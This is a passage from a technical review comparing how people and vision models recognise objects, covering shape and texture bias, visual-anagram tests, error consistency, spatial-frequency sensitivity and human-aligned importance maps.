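| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training methods | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

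(The paper also lists some of these figures as plain accuracies. The difference is small, because every observer in the table was right on at least 93% of the intact photographs.)

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, not texture. The 6 by 6 shuffle leaves tiny patches of fur or metal intact but still removes almost three quarters of the standard ResNet-50's accuracy, so the network certainly does more than add up evidence from such patches. The 2018 results for networks limited to 9-by-9-pixel windows therefore showed that local texture is enough to do fairly well on ImageNet, but not that a normal network uses nothing else.

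The pattern also held for a ResNet-50 tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It kept 24% of its accuracy on average after the 6 by 6 shuffle and 62% after smoothing. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing in 88% of the classes. Zebras, corn and spider's webs were among the classes whose recognition depended unusually little on local shape.

However, the two manipulations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the fine detail, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the edge structure. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% must come from this imbalance. They acknowledge that no filter can remove one cue completely without affecting the others, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

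A large drop is also ambiguous, because it may mean either that a network depends on shape or that it recognises unusual pictures poorly. People and CLIP have a stronger shape bias than the standard ResNet-50, yet they lose far less accuracy when the pieces are shuffled. They can probably recognise an animal from one intact piece, such as an eye or a paw, so their smaller drop doesn't show that they depend less on shape.

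Comparing people with networks avoids the problem of unequal strength, because both saw the same altered images. After smoothing, the standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy, while people lost only 2%. The network therefore depends on fine texture more than people do, or at least works less well without it. That part of the 2018 conclusion still holds, as does the finding that these networks usually follow texture when shape and texture conflict. The evidence no longer supports the broader claims that they recognise ordinary objects mainly by texture, or that convolutional networks must do so.

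CLIP is within about three points of people in every column, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to learning from images with text. But CLIP is the only model trained this way in their comparison, and DeiT, a vision transformer designed to learn from ImageNet alone, comes nearly as close. Newer training methods also more than doubled what ResNet-50 kept after the 6 by 6 shuffle. A human-like pattern on this test therefore doesn't require hundreds of millions of images. However, some of the newer methods erase or replace parts of training images, which may have prepared the networks for shuffled pictures.

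### Local contours and overall shape

A network can depend on contours without combining them into an overall shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested this on AlexNet and VGG-19, two early convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

The first experiment used 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. Unlike the cue-conflict images, these had no texture in the background. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for five images and the texture for four, so it mostly recognised neither. It gave the shape class a higher probability than the texture class for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. In pilot tests, people readily named the shapes.

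The networks also failed completely on glass figurines and outline drawings but recognised some plain silhouettes. Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks were using short stretches of contour. To check, they took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a follow-up from 2023, describes the same pair of tests:

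- They scrambled the positions of the object's parts but kept many of the local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before.
- They kept the overall shape but changed the contour locally. People had no difficulty, while the networks could no longer classify the silhouettes.

The same changes affected people and networks in opposite ways. This is much stronger evidence than low accuracy alone that they represent shape differently. If a network were simply bad at recognizing silhouettes, both changes should have lowered its accuracy.

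This is compatible with people keeping 97% of their accuracy after Burgert and colleagues' 3 by 3 shuffle, because a ninth of a photograph can still contain most of a cat's face, with fur and colour. A piece of a black silhouette contains only a bit of outline. People need the overall arrangement when they have no other cues, so shuffled photographs are a poor test of whether an observer can use it.

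Baker and colleagues' conclusion that networks have no access to global shape applies to the two networks they tested, both of which predate vision transformers and web-scale training.

### Different objects made from the same pieces

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, working with Thomas Fel, designed a test in which local cues can't give the answer. It uses visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made of exactly the same pieces in different positions. One arrangement shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. Doshi and colleagues made each pair with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise:

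1. They chose two animals and a random way of rearranging the 16 squares of a 4 by 4 grid.
2. They started from random noise and had the generator work out which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf.
3. They rearranged the squares of the same noisy picture and had the generator do the same for an elephant.
4. They put the squares of the second result back in their original positions, combined it with the first result and removed a little of the noise.
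5. They repeated this until a clear picture emerged, then added detail in a second round at higher resolution.

Every step moves the picture towards both animals at once, so each square becomes part of a wolf in one position and part of an elephant in another. The prompts specified the same black paint texture on a grey background, so neither the texture nor the background indicates which animal is shown.

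The test has 72 pairs of pictures from nine animal categories. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Guessing would give 1/81, or about 1%. A model that judged each square separately and added up the evidence would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could never get a pair right.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
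| BagNet-33, limited to 33-pixel windows | 61% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images | 76% | 24% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84% | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75% | 78% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | – | 78% |

The best of the 86 models came close to the score of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. Moving the squares creates new patterns where they meet, and a network might have recognised the animals from these seams. But BagNet got almost no pairs right even though its windows are large enough to cover the seams, which suggests that the seams alone are not enough.

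Two of the vision transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet but scored 24% and 78% on the anagrams, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this ability. Shape bias is only a moderate guide, since its corrected version had a correlation of 0.64 with the anagram score and so accounts for about 41% of the variation in that score. Stylised training and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. They seem to make networks use texture less without teaching them to combine distant parts.

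The top-scoring models, from the DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families, were all trained on large image collections, but the amount of data alone does not predict the score. DINOv2 was among the best with 142 million training images, while the SWSL ResNet-50 was not, despite having 940 million. These models also differ in architecture and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

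Doshi and colleagues think the training objective matters most. DINOv2 learns to give a small crop of an image the same description as a larger view, which rewards it for relating parts to the whole. Matching an image with its caption may have a similar effect. Architecture also matters. Versions of ViT-B/16 that encode the position of each patch relative to the others scored between 39% and 53%, compared with 24% for the standard version.

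To find the source of DINOv2's ability, the team also prevented each patch from using information more than one or two patches away. The anagram score collapsed, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking information from nearby patches instead made little difference. In EVA-CLIP, the last layers responded more similarly to two different pictures of a wolf than to a wolf and an elephant made from the same squares. In ResNet-50, the pair made from the same squares still produced the more similar responses in the last layers.

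This largely answers Baker and colleagues' objection for the best recent models, which can clearly use the arrangement of parts. It is less certain that they use it as people do, because a model that is simply better at recognising unusual pictures would also get more pairs right. Doshi and colleagues note that low-scoring models could often recognise one picture of a pair, which counts against this explanation. The models ranked in nearly the same order on a later set of 1,440 pairs, so the small number of pairs in the earlier set isn't a serious problem.

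A model that combines parts well does not necessarily make human-like errors either. SigLIP got 78% of the anagram pairs right, but in *More Accurate, Less Human*, a SigLIP model shared few of people's errors on silhouettes. Doshi and colleagues did not measure error consistency, so it is unknown whether it is related to anagram accuracy across their 86 models.

### What a preference for shape still reveals

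The cue-conflict test is still useful. A model's preference for shape or texture may decide its answer when an object's surface is misleading, as with a toy elephant covered in striped cloth. The basic result is also reproducible. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 22.2% for a standard ResNet-50, compared with 22.1% in the original study. They criticize how that number is interpreted. Doshi and colleagues also regard shape bias as a valuable way to compare preferences, as long as it isn't treated as sufficient evidence of good shape representation.

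For the largest models, researchers have often measured only preference. ViT-22B and Imagen have shape biases of 87% and 99%, but none of these studies tested them. Those scores do not show how much the models depend on shape in ordinary photographs or whether they could solve anagrams.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) report such a result more carefully in *The Shape of Events*. They trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so captures edges more reliably than surfaces. The ResNet-34's shape bias rose towards the human level. Citing Burgert and colleagues, they describe this as a shift in preference towards shape, not as proof that the network depends less on texture. They tested dependence separately by shuffling pieces of the images. Accuracy fell more steeply than in an ordinary ResNet-34, as expected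 if the network depended more on connected outlines.

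## Which non-human cues the remaining disagreement points to

If a model recognised objects the way people do, the same images should be hard for both. Low error consistency is therefore evidence that models and people process images differently, and this evidence is strongest when kappa, the measure of error consistency, is near 0. Most current models score between 0.2 and 0.3 with people, which is well below the human level but means that some images are hard for both.

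Kappa doesn't identify the cue behind a disagreement. One model might rely on fur texture, another on the background, and a third might separate cars from trucks in an unusual way, yet all three could have the same kappa. Finding the cue takes other evidence, such as which models share errors, which kinds of noise disrupt them, and which parts of an image affect their answers.

### Errors that models share

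ImageNet-trained networks agree with one another more than people do about which images are hard. Geirhos and colleagues found this in 2020 on cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes, although their readout may have inflated the agreement. In their 2021 survey, they found that standard, self-supervised and adversarially trained networks and vision transformers also made similar errors on sketches.

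They suggested that these networks fail on the same images because they learned the same shortcuts from the same training data. A more flexible architecture would make little difference, since it could learn those shortcuts too. Shared shortcuts would also fit the finding that an image altered to fool one network often fools others.

If the hypothesis is right, different architectures trained on the same images should share more errors than two copies of one architecture trained on different images. A ResNet-50 should also share more errors with a flexible network than with one too limited to learn the same shortcuts. The limited network was BagNet-9, which processes an image only through windows 9 pixels wide. The table gives each network's error consistency with a standard ResNet-50.

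| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised images | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

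Both predictions hold on all five sets, but two of the differences are small. On silhouettes, changing the training images lowered agreement only from 0.71 to 0.67. The lack of texture in silhouettes can't fully explain this, because edge drawings also have almost no texture and show the largest difference. On cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 agreed with BagNet-9 nearly as much as with the vision transformer. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn a similar rule for these images, but accept that the hypothesis may be wrong.

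Unequal accuracy could account for some of the other differences. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images was presumably much more accurate on such images than the standard one, and such a gap limits how high their kappa can be. Even so, the results make the training images a likely source of many of the errors that networks share. This fits the finding that CLIP and the SWSL models, which learned from other images, made more human-like errors on sketches. The results don't show which shortcuts the networks share.

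### Spatial frequencies that disrupt networks

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, looked for the cue by comparing the level of detail that people and networks depend on. They adapted a method from hearing research that adds noise to one frequency band at a time and measures how much recognition worsens.

The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, reduced the contrast to 20% and added random noise confined to a band one octave wide. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so one band ran from about 20 to 40 pairs of light and dark stripes across the image. They tested seven bands, from very coarse to very fine, at four noise strengths. For each band, they found the strength at which an observer's accuracy fell to 50%. If weak noise was enough, the observer was sensitive to that band. They fitted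 a bell curve to the results and measured its width at half its height. Vision scientists call the range under such a curve a channel.

The channel of the 14 people was 1.00 octave wide, meaning its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Earlier studies of how people recognise letters and striped patterns found about the same width. The channels of the 76 networks were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, so the highest frequency in each was about 5 to 63 times the lowest. Noise too fine or too coarse to affect people still disrupted the networks. The exact human width is uncertain because the noise bands were themselves an octave wide, but the difference from the networks is large.

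The 76 networks included Noisy Student and the SWSL models, which were trained on hundreds of millions of images. Their channels were still more than twice as wide as the human channel, so much larger training sets had not removed the difference.

Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Channel width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. This is only a correlation, and adversarial training is an exception, because it widened the channel but also raised shape bias in the 2021 survey. A network can therefore classify by shape more often while becoming less like people in which frequencies affect it.

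Noise in a frequency band might also disrupt a network's calculations even if the network gets little useful information from that band, so sensitivity to noise doesn't necessarily show reliance on a cue. Subramanian and colleagues note that, in people, filtering frequencies out of an image gives different results from adding noise at those frequencies. The clearest evidence that fine detail contributes to the consistency gap comes from Wolff and colleagues, who found that a model's errors became more human-like when they blurred the test images to remove that detail.

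### Image regions that people and models use

People and networks can also rely on cues in different parts of an image. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared where 84 networks and people find these cues. Their human data came from two games. In Clicktionary, one player selects the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object, and those parts appear on a blank canvas until a second player can name the object. ClickMe replaces the second player with a neural network. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet photographs and Clicktionary covers 200.

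For each network, the team calculated how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the class score. They ranked the pixels by this effect and correlated the ranking with the human one. Maps from two random halves of the human players correlated at 0.66, and the team expressed each network's correlation as a percentage of that figure.

DenseNet121, an ImageNet-trained convolutional network, matched people most closely, scoring 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. More accurate networks matched people less well. The most accurate, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly but scored only 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which classified 63% correctly. Half of the networks did no better than a single average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture regardless of what is in it.

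People tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. Networks gave more weight to the surroundings.

The team also tested how quickly accuracy improves as more of the important parts become visible. They showed 199 people photographs in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible against a noisy background. Participants had 550 milliseconds to see each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. Again, the more accurate networks resembled people less. This result doesn't depend on the pixel calculation, which can produce misleading maps. But the network closest to people was BagNet-33, which can hardly use the arrangement of an object's parts, so a close match on this test is weak evidence of human-like recognition.

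Accurate networks don't have to use such different regions. Fel and colleagues trained four networks to classify images and match the ClickMe maps at the same time, a method they call the neural harmonizer. In simplified form, training minimises

total loss = classification loss + λ × map difference

where the map difference compares the most important regions for people and the network at several levels of detail, and λ sets how much the match counts. A vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4%. The harmonised networks also became more human-like on the timed test, although their training had not included it. Whatever the transformer had gained from non-human regions, it did not need them to reach its original accuracy.

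### Whether more accurate models use less human-like regions

Three years later, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) reported results for hundreds of models, including newer ones, in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. The models' match with ClickMe rose with ImageNet accuracy up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then fell sharply. Linsley and colleagues name background textures, watermarks and written labels among the cues that people use less than models do. Their evidence for these cues is example maps, which don't show how often each cue determines a model's answer.

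The study also does not show that larger training sets cause the decline. Among the less accurate models, the training data and method helped to predict how well a model's regions matched people's, but no property that Linsley and colleagues examined, including the training data, did so among the more accurate ones.

The models' last stage of training may also matter. All of them had trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, which rewards telling similar dog breeds apart and may lead a model to use small details and backgrounds. In an earlier study, fine-tuning on ImageNet greatly reduced CLIP's shape bias. A web-scale model might therefore use more human-like image regions before fine-tuning than after.

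The adversarially trained network's top ranking is also hard to interpret. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in pixels, and the importance maps measure that sensitivity, so its maps may match people's partly because they are cleaner. But adversarial training also raised error consistency with people in the 2021 survey, so the better match may be real.

Two studies from 2026 held the training data constant and varied other factors. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks to predict labels, as an ordinary classifier does, and to learn which images are probable, as an image generator does. They varied only the balance between these two goals. With labels alone, the important regions were diffuse and scattered. The important regions matched ClickMe best when the generative goal had 30% of the weight. Error consistency with people was highest at about 50%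 to 60%, and shape bias kept rising as the weight increased, so the three kinds of human-likeness did not peak together. The low scores at the generative extreme are less informative, because a network trained only to model images never learns the categories.

In the other study, *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four models to write captions, using two image encoders and two kinds of language decoder, the part that writes the words. They compared each model's attention, the weight it gave to different parts of an image, with the eye movements of 49 people on 200 photographs. The models with an LSTM, an older type of decoder, reached 81–89% of the average match between two people's eye movements, while those with a transformer decoder reached 47–74%.

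The better match did not extend to every aspect of attention. When the task changed from describing the scene to describing what someone in it was paying attention to, the LSTM models changed their attention less than people did, and the transformer models changed theirs more. The LSTM models also spread their attention widely. Architecture can therefore alter the apparent match considerably without any change in training data, and a model can attend to the same places as people without adjusting its attention to the task as they do.

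Brain recordings don't settle the matter. Linsley and colleagues report that as models' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, they got better at predicting activity in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream, but got worse beyond that point. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) makes a similar case but acknowledges that larger models have become more human-like in some behavioural tests. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) found that larger DINO models predicted activity in higher-level areas of the human brain more accurately. In Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled training runs, the prediction of brain activity levelled off rather than declined.

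It is also unclear how much these differences in the image regions that models and people rely on contribute to the consistency gap. The ClickMe comparisons use ordinary photographs, while the gap was measured on altered ones, where noise or blur may have destroyed the background cues. Testing harmonised networks on the model-vs-human images would show whether relying on more human-like regions leads to more human-like errors.

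### Other reasons why people and models disagree

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the models had access to finer detail than the people in the benchmark could see. The pictures were shown briefly and covered only 3 degrees of the visual field, or less than 6 centimetres on the screen. When a model uses detail that people couldn't make out, the two differ in the information available to them, and not necessarily in strategy. This can't explain the wider channels that Subramanian and colleagues found, because their participants had unlimited time to look.

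A model and a person may also see the same thing but name it differently. A pickup could be a car or a truck, and if they choose different names, only one of them is right. This doesn't seem to be the main problem, at least for CLIP. Using 80 prompts per class instead of one changed how CLIP divided images among the categories and made it much more accurate, but barely changed its error consistency with people. However, better prompts can't be expected to remove every difference in category boundaries. If those differences were important, disagreements should be concentrated in similar categories, such as cars and trucks, but kappa can't show whether they are.

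Human lapses, such as clicking on the wrong category, are a weaker explanation. They lower agreement between two people more than agreement between a person and a model, because both people have them. Suppose two people would be right and wrong on exactly the same images if neither had lapses. If each instead answers a tenth of the images independently of what they show, with the same overall accuracy, their kappa would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A model with the same vision and no lapses would have a kappa of 0.90 with each person. Lapses therefore tend to make the consistency gap look smaller than it is.

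The exception would be lapses that happen on the same images for everyone. If all participants saw the images in the same order and grew tired towards the end, they would share errors that had nothing to do with vision. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the images separately for each person to prevent this.

### Why a non-human cue is not necessarily spurious

A cue is non-human if people don't use it. It is spurious if it predicts the label only because of a coincidence in the data, as when most photographs of one kind of object carry the same watermark. A non-human cue need not be spurious. The fine pattern of an animal's fur may be invisible to someone who sees the picture for a fifth of a second, but it is a real property of the animal. People can also rely on spurious cues, as when they take a blurred shape for a cow because it is in a field.

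Blurring lowered the model's accuracy even on altered images, which suggests that the fine detail it removed had helped the model more often than it had misled it, at least on those images.

The image regions are harder to judge. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that accurate networks have found better cues than people use and that they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain many errors. Linsley and colleagues suggest that non-human strategies could be highly valuable in fields such as biomedical image analysis. A cue that no doctor would notice may be a sign of disease, or it may only show which hospital took the image. Researchers can't tell which from how much the cue differs from those that people use, so they would have to test the model on images from other hospitals.

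The standard scores can fail to reveal a spurious cue at all if it still helps networks classify the test images. According to Wolff and colleagues, the benchmark's photographs come from ImageNet's training set. Many of the distortions leave the background intact, so a background that helped a network during training can also help it in the test.

Suppose two models both recognise boats by their hulls, but the second has also learned to answer "boat" whenever it sees open water. If every test image with open water shows a boat, and both models recognise all of these boats, they will give the same answer on every test image. They will therefore have the same accuracy and the same error consistency with every person. Their shape bias will also be the same, because the cue-conflict images contain no open water.

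If the water also helps the second model recognise boats that are too blurred for people, its accuracy will rise and its error consistency may fall. But the same could happen if the model were simply better at recognising blurred hulls. A photograph of a dog swimming in the sea would distinguish between these two explanations.
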